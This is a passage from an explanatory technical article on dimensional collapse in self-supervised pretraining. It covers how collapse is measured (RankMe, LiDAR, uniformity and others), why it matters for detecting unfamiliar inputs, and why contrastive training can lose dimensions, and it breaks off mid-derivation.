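# Dimensional collapse in self-supervised pretraining and what information about the input the features keep

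## What is dimensional collapse, and what has it to do with recognising unfamiliar inputs?

Dimensional collapse occurs when the vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes for its inputs vary along only some of the available directions. Researchers study it mostly in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabelled data. The training task is made from the data themselves, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph or matching two altered copies of one photograph. After this pretraining, engineers use the network as a general-purpose first stage that turns an image, a recording or a text into a vector, and they build other systems that take these vectors as input.

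Some of those systems are classifiers, and others are detectors that flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier needs only the information that separates its classes, but a detector needs whatever information makes an input unusual, and nobody knows beforehand what that will be. Pretraining can therefore discard information that no classifier needs and leave a detector unable to recognise unusual inputs.

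### Encoders, views and objectives

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method whose parts recur in most later work. SimCLR makes two *views* of each image, which are copies altered by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. An *encoder*, by default the standard image network ResNet-50, turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the *representation*. A small second network, the *projector*, maps the representation to an *embedding* of 128 numbers, and the training loss applies only to the embedding. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the encoder. In a method without a projector, the representation and the embedding are the same vector. "Feature" is a looser word for any vector taken from inside a network.

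To test what a representation contains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on its output. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SimCLR's best linear probe reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels. The features may also contain information that a linear classifier cannot extract. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) pretrained a network on speech and tested how well its features could be used to classify 41 speech sounds. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy, while a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same frozen features.

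Pretraining losses fall into families. A *joint-embedding objective* makes the embeddings of two views of one input agree. Agreement alone has a trivial solution, which is to give every input the same embedding, so each such objective needs some means of ruling that out. *Contrastive* objectives do it by pushing the embeddings of different inputs apart. The usual one is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and his co-authors introduced for predicting later parts of a signal. In SimCLR's version, a batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ embeddings, and the loss for embedding $z_i$, whose partner from the same image is $z_i'$, is

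$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant (the temperature) that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ embeddings, including the partner of $z_i$. The loss measures how well the similarities identify which of these embeddings comes from the same image as $z_i$. If every input had the same embedding, each candidate would get probability $1/(2N-1)$, and the loss would be $\log(2N-1)$, about 9.0 for a batch of 4,096. Training lowers the loss below this value, which is what random guessing would give.

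*Non-contrastive* joint-embedding objectives do not push any pairs of embeddings apart. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes two such methods, BYOL and SimSiam, together. In both, a small extra network predicts the output of one branch from the output of the other, and training passes the error back only through the predicting branch. VICReg instead adds terms to the loss that keep the variance of each embedding dimension high and the covariance between dimensions low. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the embedding of a hidden region of an image from the embedding of the visible part.

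A *reconstruction objective* compares the network's output with the input itself. A masked autoencoder, for example, hides patches of an image and rebuilds their pixels. The objective does not reward a constant representation, because the network could not use it to rebuild different images. However, the network may still leave out information that contributes little to the reconstruction.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

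The exact definitions start from the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are $N$ embeddings of dimension $d$, each with the mean embedding subtracted. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, compute

$$C = \frac{A^T A}{N}$$

and take its $d$ singular values. For a covariance matrix these equal the eigenvalues, and each one is the variance of the embeddings along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. *Complete collapse* means that all of them are zero: every input has the same embedding. *Dimensional collapse* means that some are zero and others are not, so the embeddings differ from one another but lie in a subspace of lower dimension. When all the singular values are equal, the embeddings are *isotropic*.

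If half of a set of two-dimensional embeddings are at $(1,1)$ and half at $(-1,-1)$, every entry of $C$ is 1 and its singular values are 2 and 0. Each coordinate still varies, with a variance of 1, but the second repeats the first. This is why Balestriero and colleagues describe dimensional collapse as redundancy between dimensions.

The small singular values in trained networks seldom reach exactly zero, and *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a direction as collapsed once its variance falls below a small threshold. Collapse can occur even in contrastive training, which pushes the embeddings of different inputs apart. Jing and colleagues found collapsed directions in the embeddings of SimCLR, a contrastive method.

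### Distance as a sign of unfamiliarity

An ordinary classifier is poor at detecting *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Its confidence depends on how far the input's features lie from the boundary between classes. An input can be far from all the training data and also far from that boundary, so it gets a confident label. Engineers can train several networks and check whether they disagree, but this takes several times the computation. Measuring how far a new input's features lie from those of the training inputs takes less, because it needs only one network.

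*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) explains why an input's distance from the training set can stand in for the kind of uncertainty that more data would remove. Adding a remote input to the training set reduces its distance from that set, just as it should reduce the uncertainty.

In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot compares the features of its camera image with features from its training, and asks a human expert for an instruction when the similarity is too low. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives guarantees for an agent that computes the distance from its current state to the nearest state it has already asked a mentor about. These guarantees depend on the assumption that an action that is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one. Whether that is true depends on how the state is encoded. For example,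 if a spot becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm, an encoding that treats size as one smooth dimension puts a harmless spot just under 3 mm next to a dangerous one just over it.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, turned the idea into a definition. A model has *distance awareness* if some measure of its uncertainty, $u(x)$, satisfies

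$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{train}})\big)$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and $d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{train}})$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training inputs. Uncertainty, in other words, grows with distance from the training data. The average is an odd choice if one takes it literally. With two tight, equally large clusters of training data, a point halfway between them has the same average distance as a point inside either. The agent that looks for the nearest known state does not have this problem.

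The choice of metric, $d_X$, matters more. Liu and colleagues require one that reflects meaningful differences. For sentences, it should measure difference in meaning rather than the number of letters changed. They do not supply such a metric for every kind of data, and nobody could, because it depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

For a deep network to be distance-aware in this way, its output layer must respond to distance in feature space, and distance in feature space must correspond to distance between inputs. The *bi-Lipschitz condition* expresses the second requirement. For a feature map $h$ there must be constants $0 < L_1 < L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

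$$L_1\, d_X(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d_X(x_1,x_2)$$

The upper bound means that a small change in the input cannot move the features far. The lower bound means that the features of two inputs must differ at least in proportion to the difference between the inputs. The upper bound alone does little to help detect unfamiliar inputs, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

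Liu and colleagues encourage both bounds in networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in $x$, with $\alpha < 1$, each block stretches distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. These factors multiply across blocks, so ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$ guarantee only that distances end up between about a thousandth and 58 times their original size. The guarantee also requires features with as many dimensions as the input, and most networks have far fewer. Liu and colleagues say that preserving distances strictly is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and they settle for preserving them approximately.

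### Feature collapse

When the lower bound fails, the network can map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same features as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this *feature collapse* in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated it by training a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane and then passing a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from a region with no training data ended up among the points of one class.

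The same paper also reports how well two models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, could tell these from photographs of house numbers. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 picture, so 0.5 is guessing. One model scored 0.498 without the bi-Lipschitz constraint and 0.959 with it, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was high both times (93.6% and 95.7%). But the unconstrained version used a different network architecture, and the other model improved only from 0.876 to 0.958. The constraint probably helps, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

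A network can classify perfectly and still be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each input has a shape $s$ and a colour $c$. The training set holds squares ($s=-1$) and circles ($s=1$) in colours from 0 to 1, and the label depends only on shape. A network that keeps only the shape, $h(s,c)=s$, classifies perfectly. A new circle with colour $c=10$ is 9 units from its nearest neighbour in the training data, but its feature is 1, the same as for every training circle. The upper Lipschitz bound holds with $L_2=1$, but no positive $L_1$ satisfies the lower one. A better detector would not help, because any score computed from $h$ is the same for this circle as for the others.

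The training data cannot settle whether that circle should be flagged. In their 2020 paper, van Amersfoort and his co-authors posed the same question with two random variables, only the first of which affects the label, and an input whose second variable is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. A doctor would want to know about the extreme value if the variables were medical measurements, but the network should ignore it if the second variable were the temperature on a distant planet.

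*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) gives an example of harmless information loss. A robot learned a task on tables whose colour drifted slightly during training. Ordinary training kept the colour in the robot's features, so a shift detector quickly detected the drift, and the robot failed on tables of very different colours. Removing the colour from the features stopped the detector from detecting the drift and allowed the robot to do the task on those tables.

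*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a video-game agent whose features seem to lack information about its goal. The agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent ran past it. Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for help whenever a detector found its features unusual, but this worked only about as well as asking at random moments. They then trained a policy on the altered levels to decide when to ask. Given the raw image, this policy asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the agent's features, it asked *less* often with the coin (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features do not represent the coin. Their evidence comes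 from behaviour rather than from a probe, but it is hard to explain otherwise. A detector needs information about the coin to flag that it has moved, but having that information is not enough. Their detector did even worse on the raw images, which do contain the coin, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

Features that keep only the shape are also an idealisation. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to name the shape, the texture or the colour of an object and probed them for the other two properties. The probes did worse than on an untrained network but better than chance, so training on labels had weakened the irrelevant properties without erasing them. In the example, a network with $h(s,c)=(s,\,0.1c)$ puts the strange circle 0.9 units from its nearest neighbour, and a detector can find it unless ordinary variation in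 shape is about as large.

### Two kinds of collapse, and a loss without labels

Dimensional collapse concerns how many directions a set of embeddings varies in, while feature collapse concerns whether the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. Either can occur without the other. Suppose that shape takes two numbers to describe, uncorrelated and equally variable. A two-dimensional feature consisting of those numbers is isotropic, with no collapsed direction, but it carries no information about colour, so inputs that differ only in colour get the same embedding. Now let inputs differ in a single number $t$ and map each to $(t,t)$. The embeddings fill only one of the two dimensions, but the distance between any two inputs is only multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. The two conditions can also occur together, as they did when the plane shrank to a line.

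In the shape-and-colour example, the features lose colour because the labels depend on shape and can be predicted without it. Self-supervised pretraining has no labels, so this cause is absent, but the features may lose colour for other reasons. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them by colour alone. Chen and colleagues distort the colours to prevent this, and the embeddings of the recoloured views can then match only if they leave out much of the colour information.

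A linear autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input instead keeps the directions in which the data vary most, even if they don't separate the classes. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example with two classes. On the first axis, the classes have means $-1$ and $1$ and each has variance 1, so the variance over all the data is 2. On the second axis, both classes have mean 0 and variance 3, so the variance over all the data is 3. A linear autoencoder that can keep only one number keeps the position on the second axis and loses the difference between the classes.

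Mukhoti and colleagues thought that contrastive pretraining on very large datasets might produce features in which distance is a good measure of how unfamiliar an input is, but their own experiments used networks trained with labels. Whether they were right depends on whether contrastive pretraining without labels keeps the properties that make an input unfamiliar.

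## How is collapse measured, and what do the measures predict?

Complete collapse is easy to detect because every feature has zero variance, but dimensional collapse is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed at least six ways to measure it. Most of them wanted to help people who pretrain networks on unlabelled data choose a learning rate, a temperature and a stopping point when they have no labels for comparing the results.

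### Counting directions

Stack $N$ embeddings of dimension $d$ as the rows of a matrix $Z$, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The rank of $Z$ is the number of singular values above zero. In practice rounding errors keep nearly all of them above zero, so numerical software counts those above a threshold. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, give a common rule:

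$$\mathrm{rank}(Z) = \#\{k : \sigma_k > \epsilon \cdot \max(N,d) \cdot \sigma_1\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is about $10^{-7}$ for 32-bit floating-point numbers, so for 25,600 embeddings the threshold is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. All directions above the threshold count equally, even those barely above it, and the rest are not counted.

Garrido and colleagues therefore use the *effective rank*, a smooth count that they call RankMe. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

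$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four singular values have shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is $-0.7\log 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.94$, and its exponential, the effective rank, is about 2.56. Four equal shares have entropy $\log 4$ and an effective rank of 4.

Some authors start from the covariance matrix instead. Its singular values are proportional to the squares of those of $Z$ if the embeddings have mean zero. The shares in the example then become 0.942, 0.019, 0.019 and 0.019, and the effective rank falls to about 1.33 even though the embeddings are the same. An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which singular values were used. It also matters whether the mean is subtracted. RankMe does not subtract it, so a component that all the embeddings share can count as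 the largest direction even though it does not distinguish between inputs.

| Measure | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded rank | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank of the singular values | 2.56 | 4 |
| Effective rank of their squares | 1.33 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.06 | 4 |
| Condition number | 7 | 1 |

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested the condition number in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* and found it a poor guide to quality. It correlated with linear-probe accuracy, but the correlation vanished when they classified by nearest neighbours instead. They concluded that the correlation had mostly reflected how they fitted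 the probe.

Another measure, α-ReQ, describes the shape of the whole spectrum by fitting a power law $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, in decreasing order. If $\alpha = 0$, every direction has the same variance. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if $\alpha = 1$, and a hundredth if $\alpha = 2$. Agrawal and colleagues proposed the measure in 2022 and argued that features are best when $\alpha$ is near 1. The theorem behind this claim concerns linear networks in the limit of infinitely many dimensions.

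The estimate of $\alpha$ depends heavily on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. In the four-direction example, fitting a straight line to all four eigenvalues on logarithmic axes gives $\alpha \approx 2.9$, while leaving out the first gives $\alpha = 0$. Arputharaj and colleagues leave out the first nine eigenvalues and the last 10%. Sometimes no power law fits, as Garrido and colleagues report for the embeddings in their experiments.

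All these measures depend only on the singular values, which a linear map can change arbitrarily, as Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiDAR*. Multiplying the last three directions in the example by seven raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 4 without adding any information. It does change the distances between embeddings, because the last three directions now contribute as much as the first.

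### Variation between images and between views

Thilak and colleagues wanted a rank that ignores variation with no bearing on the training task. LiDAR, short for linear discriminant analysis rank, treats each image as a class of its own, with its views as the members of the class. The calculation takes $n$ images and $q$ views of each. For I-JEPA, an image JEPA, 1,000 images and 50 views were enough. The matrix $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the images' mean embeddings. The matrix $\Sigma_w$ is the average covariance of the views around the mean of their own image, plus a small multiple of the identity so that it has an inverse. LiDAR is then the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of

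$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Suppose the embeddings have two directions, each with a total variance of 5. Along the first, 4.5 of the variance lies between images and 0.5 between views of the same image. Along the second, 0.5 lies between images and 4.5 between views. The effective rank is 2, because the two total variances are equal. LiDAR uses the ratio of between-image to between-view variance, which is 9 for the first direction and 1/9 for the second, and gives 1.07. This means that only one direction distinguishes images reliably.

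LiDAR discounts variation between views of the same input, which makes sense as long as that variation is noise. But views differ in whatever the augmentation changes, and people usually choose augmentations with classification in mind. If the views differ in colour, a direction that encodes colour adds little to LiDAR, although a detector might need that direction to find a strangely coloured input.

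### Evenness on the sphere

Many joint-embedding methods scale every embedding to length 1, which places it on a sphere. For this case Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed the uniformity loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\Big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ are independent inputs, $f$ gives the embedding, and $t$ is a constant, usually 2. Close pairs raise the loss, so a lower value means more even spreading. Complete collapse gives 0. Wang and Isola proved that the even distribution, and no other, has the lowest possible loss, which in $m$ dimensions is $-2t + \log {}_0F_1(;\tfrac{m}{2};t^2)$. The function ${}_0F_1$ is a hypergeometric series that approaches 1 as $m$ grows, so the lowest value approaches $-2t$, or $-4$.

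This formula gives a loss of about $-3.97$ for embeddings spread evenly over all 256 dimensions of a space, and about $-3.84$ for embeddings spread evenly over only 51 of them. Losing four fifths of the dimensions therefore changes the loss by only about 3% of its range. The change is small because random directions are nearly perpendicular in 51 dimensions as well as in 256, so most pairs of embeddings are about $\sqrt 2$ apart in both cases.

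Duplicated coordinates make the problem plainer still. Write every coordinate of an embedding twice and divide by $\sqrt 2$, so that the length stays 1. For any two embeddings $z$ and $z'$,

$$\Big\|\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(z,z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(z',z')\Big\|^2 = \tfrac12\big(\|z-z'\|^2+\|z-z'\|^2\big) = \|z-z'\|^2$$

Duplicating every coordinate of the embeddings and then rescaling them to their original length changes no distances, so the uniformity loss stays the same even though half of the dimensions now repeat the other half. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) made a slightly different version of this objection in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*. They duplicated the coordinates without rescaling, which doubles the squared distances and improves the score. They also padded the embeddings with zeros, which leaves the score unchanged. Effective rank also stays the same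 under duplication and rescaling, but one can compare it with the number of available dimensions, which has doubled.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues measure how far the embeddings are from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/m$ in each of the $m$ directions. In high dimensions this closely approximates an even spread over the sphere. Their distance is the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Treating the embeddings as normally distributed too, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, they get

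$$\mathcal{W}_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + 1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \tfrac{2}{\sqrt m}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})}$$

For unit-length embeddings with mean zero that spread evenly over $k$ of the $m$ directions, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{k/m}}$. This is 0 when the embeddings use every direction, 0.77 when they use half and 1.05 when they use a fifth. $\mathcal{W}_2$ also separates real methods more clearly than the uniformity loss does. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a method that decorrelates the embedding dimensions, had uniformity losses of $-3.75$ and $-3.91$, and $\mathcal{W}_2$ values of 1.04 and 0.22.

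$\mathcal{W}_2$ depends only on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Suppose the embeddings are split equally among the $2m$ points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere. Their mean is zero and their variance is $1/m$ in every direction, so $\mathcal{W}_2$ is 0, the best possible score, even though there are only $2m$ different embeddings.

A measure based on distances between neighbours detects this. *T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of straight links that connects all the embeddings. If 10,000 embeddings are divided among the 512 axis points of a 256-dimensional space, the tree has 511 links of length $\sqrt 2$ and the rest have length zero, which comes to 0.07 per embedding. If the embeddings were spread evenly, most would be more than 1 away from their nearest neighbour, and the tree would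 be at least ten times as long.

The tree also contains information about dimension, because its length grows with the number of points $n$ roughly as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the set they come from. Ten times as many points make the tree about 3.2 times as long in two dimensions and 7.9 times as long in ten. Mordacq and colleagues tested the measure on 10,000 random points in 1,024 dimensions by setting a growing fraction of the coordinates to zero. The average length fell as the fraction grew, much as Fang and colleagues' measure worsened. However, the length depends only on distances, so duplicating and rescaling the coordinates does not change it. It also depends on the scale of the embeddings, which therefore has to be fixed first. (Both groups also used their measures as training losses.)

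### Local dimension

Embeddings can vary in every direction overall and still lie on a curve or surface with fewer dimensions. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance along both axes, so their effective rank is 2. But near any one point, the circle is almost a straight line, so the local dimension is 1. The training method LDReg (local dimensionality regularisation) targets this local dimension.

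One estimator compares the distance $r_1$ from each embedding to its nearest neighbour with the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. In a high-dimensional set, the number of points within a radius grows quickly as the radius increases, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. The estimated dimension is one divided by the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$. Arputharaj and colleagues, who average the estimate over batches of inputs, note that it is somewhat too low when the true dimension is above 20. Averaging can also hide a collapse in one small region.

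### How well do the measures predict accuracy?

Garrido and colleagues studied 110 networks pretrained with five joint-embedding methods, using 11 labelled datasets. They computed RankMe, an estimate of effective rank, from the embeddings of 25,600 images and compared it with the accuracy of linear probes. Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally had more accurate probes. A high rank was necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient, and some degenerate networks had full rank. Among VICReg networks tested on classifying photographs of car models, the most accurate one did not have the highest rank.

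Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by accuracy on ImageNet labels lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. Choosing by α-ReQ often worked about as well as choosing by RankMe. But when each was used to choose a learning rate for VICReg, the embeddings of the network selected with α-ReQ gave 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.7% for the one selected with RankMe.

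Garrido and colleagues warn against using RankMe to compare different methods, because rank is not the only thing that affects accuracy. They also computed it on the projector's output, while the probes used the representation, and the two can differ. Sun, Feng and colleagues (*SADL*, 2026) found that in networks that predict the results of a robot's actions, the projector's output could look well spread while a component common to all inputs dominated the representation.

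Rank limits what a linear probe can compute from the features. The probe multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant, so the rank of its output is at most one more than the rank of its input, and it cannot reproduce regression targets of much higher rank. Classification can work with much lower rank. If each of 1,000 classes occupied its own short arc of a circle, a straight line could separate any class from the others, so two dimensions would be enough. High rank is therefore not mathematically necessary for accurate classification, although it is observed in the good networks that people train.

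LiDAR usually predicted accuracy better than RankMe. Thilak and colleagues compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that a measure ranks in the same order as the probe's accuracy does, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order. The middle column gives RankMe computed on augmented images, a variant that Thilak and colleagues added because it did better than the original.

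| Networks | RankMe | RankMe, augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A measure with a high τ can still rank a poor network first. Among the I-JEPA networks with random settings, augmented RankMe had the highest τ, but the network it ranked first reached only 53.4% on ImageNet. The network with the highest LiDAR reached 61.2%, and the best network reached 69.0%. Stopping at the highest effective rank would not have worked for I-JEPA either, because the rank rose early in training and then fell, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank. For VICReg, LiDAR did well on the representation, but its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative when Thilak and colleagues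 computed it on high-dimensional embeddings.

Uniformity predicts accuracy only together with *alignment*, which is how close the embeddings of two views of the same image are. Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and the best ones scored well on both. When they trained one mediocre encoder further, improving either property alone lowered its accuracy, while improving both raised it.

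In the broadest comparison, Arputharaj and colleagues tested seven measures on 260 vision models and six datasets. The local estimate of dimension predicted accuracy most reliably, but the reliability of every measure, including this one, depended on the architecture and the training objective.

These studies all compare the measures with performance on labelled tasks. Garrido and colleagues report that RankMe predicts performance on "out-of-distribution" datasets, by which they mean how accurately a probe trained with labels from a new dataset classifies that dataset's images. They did not test whether the features reveal that an image comes from a new dataset.

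### A decline that most measures missed

With photographs, nobody knows what an encoder ought to have learned, so it is hard to check whether a rising measure reflects more information. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by generating the images. Apart from random grain, each image depended only on three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy. Kakati trained small vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) with LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic normal distribution. The two views of an image shared all three numbers, so making the views agree did not require the encoder to discard any of them.

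At regular checkpoints, Kakati measured how well a linear probe could recover the three numbers from the representation. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Nearly all the declining encoders lost the same combination of the three numbers, but the probe could still recover the other combinations. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling and the effective rank rose. Part of this rise occurred because RankMe doesn't subtract the mean, and the mean's share of the spectrum shrank. Kakati also computed the effective rank with the mean subtracted for 13 runs, and it still rose in 11 of them.

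Kakati tracked eleven signals that need no labels, including LiDAR, α-ReQ and the local estimate of dimension. On eight of them, the runs that had declined scored better than the runs that had not. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe, the highest LiDAR or the lowest loss gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance that the probe explains) a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint. Taking the last checkpoint gave the same median shortfall. Selecting by α-ReQ tended to pick early checkpoints, which helped in the runs that declined and hurt in the others.

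The evidence comes from one image generator and small encoders, and only three of ten runs declined with the recommended weight on the term that spreads the embeddings. The probes show that the combination became harder to read, but it may still have been present in the features. Even so, this is close to the failure that matters for detection, because a detector might struggle to recognise an image that was unusual only in that combination. The encoder would still have appeared to be improving by most of the measures.

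### Measures computed on familiar inputs

A more basic reason not to treat these measures as predictions about unfamiliar inputs is that researchers compute them on familiar ones. In the earlier example of squares ($s=-1$) and circles ($s=1$), suppose every training input has colour $c=0$. An encoder with $h(s,c)=(s,c)$ then gives training features that vary in only one of two dimensions, which is dimensional collapse by definition. But it places a circle of colour 10 ten units away from every training circle, so a detector can easily find it.

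A second encoder, with $h(s,c)=(s,0)$, gives the same features as the first for every training input, but maps the strange circle to the same features as the ordinary ones. Every measure that uses only the features of the training inputs therefore has the same value for both encoders. LiDAR could differ between them, but only if the augmentation changed the colour.

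## Why do embeddings lose dimensions when the loss pushes them apart?

Embeddings can lose dimensions during contrastive training, even though the loss pushes those of different images apart and would be expected to spread them in every available direction. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs with 128-dimensional embeddings and computed the singular values on the validation images. Some had dropped to zero, about 30 according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), a summary by two of the researchers. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) also reports dimensional collapse in SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

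In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Hua, Wang and colleagues had already described dimensional collapse in a method without repulsion. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 only to make the embeddings of two views agree, and every image ended up at the same point. They then added batch normalisation, which rescales each embedding dimension to mean 0 and variance 1 within a batch. This rules out a single point, but the embeddings then lay close to a line. With 128 dimensions, the average correlation between dimensions was 0.99, and a linear probe reached 70.9%, compared with 84.4% when they also removed the correlations. Agreement is easier on a line because the network has to keep only one number per image stable across views, and the training loss was 7.0 with the correlations and 39.0 without them.

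Repulsion can fail to prevent dimensional collapse because it pushes embeddings apart only along the line between them. If all the embeddings lie in a plane through the origin, every push lies in that plane too, so no embedding leaves it. In a linear network, repulsion can therefore widen an existing spread but cannot create one in a direction where the embeddings don't vary. The number of dimensions used then depends on how quickly a small initial spread grows or shrinks during training.

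### Augmentation stronger than the data

Jing and colleagues begin with a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, and treat augmentation as random noise added to the input. They use a version of InfoNCE based on squared distances, without scaling the embeddings to length 1. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The force on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings. Each of these differences equals $W$ times a difference between inputs, so $W$ appears in its own rate of change:

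$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^T - \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^T$$

Here $x_i'$ is the other view of image $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that the similarities assign to image $j$ as the partner of image $i$. The first sum is a weighted covariance of the data, and the second is a weighted covariance of the augmentation. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is

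$$W(t) = W(0)\exp(Xt)$$

Along each eigenvector of $X$, the weights change by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Suppose the weighted data variance is 1 in two directions, and the augmentation has variance 0.8 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The eigenvalues are then $+0.2$ and $-0.5$. By $t=10$, the weights have grown by a factor of about 7.4 in the first direction and shrunk to about 0.007 of their original size in the second. The variance of the embeddings depends on the square of the weights, so if the two directions started equal, the first now has about 1.2 million times the variance of the second.

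Jing and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 input dimensions, adding noise to eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, some of the singular values of $W$ vanished.

The calculation assumes a linear network and a fixed $X$, although $X$ depends on the probabilities $\alpha_{ij}$, which depend on $W$ and so change during training. Jing and colleagues concede that in a nonlinear network, what counts as strong augmentation would depend on the network's capacity and on more complicated properties of the augmentation and the data. They also doubt that the capacity of large networks is limited enough for this mechanism to explain collapse in practice.

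### Slow growth in networks with several layers

Their other explanation works even when the augmentation is weak and every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive. It needs at least two layers, $z = W_2W_1x$, whose weights change according to

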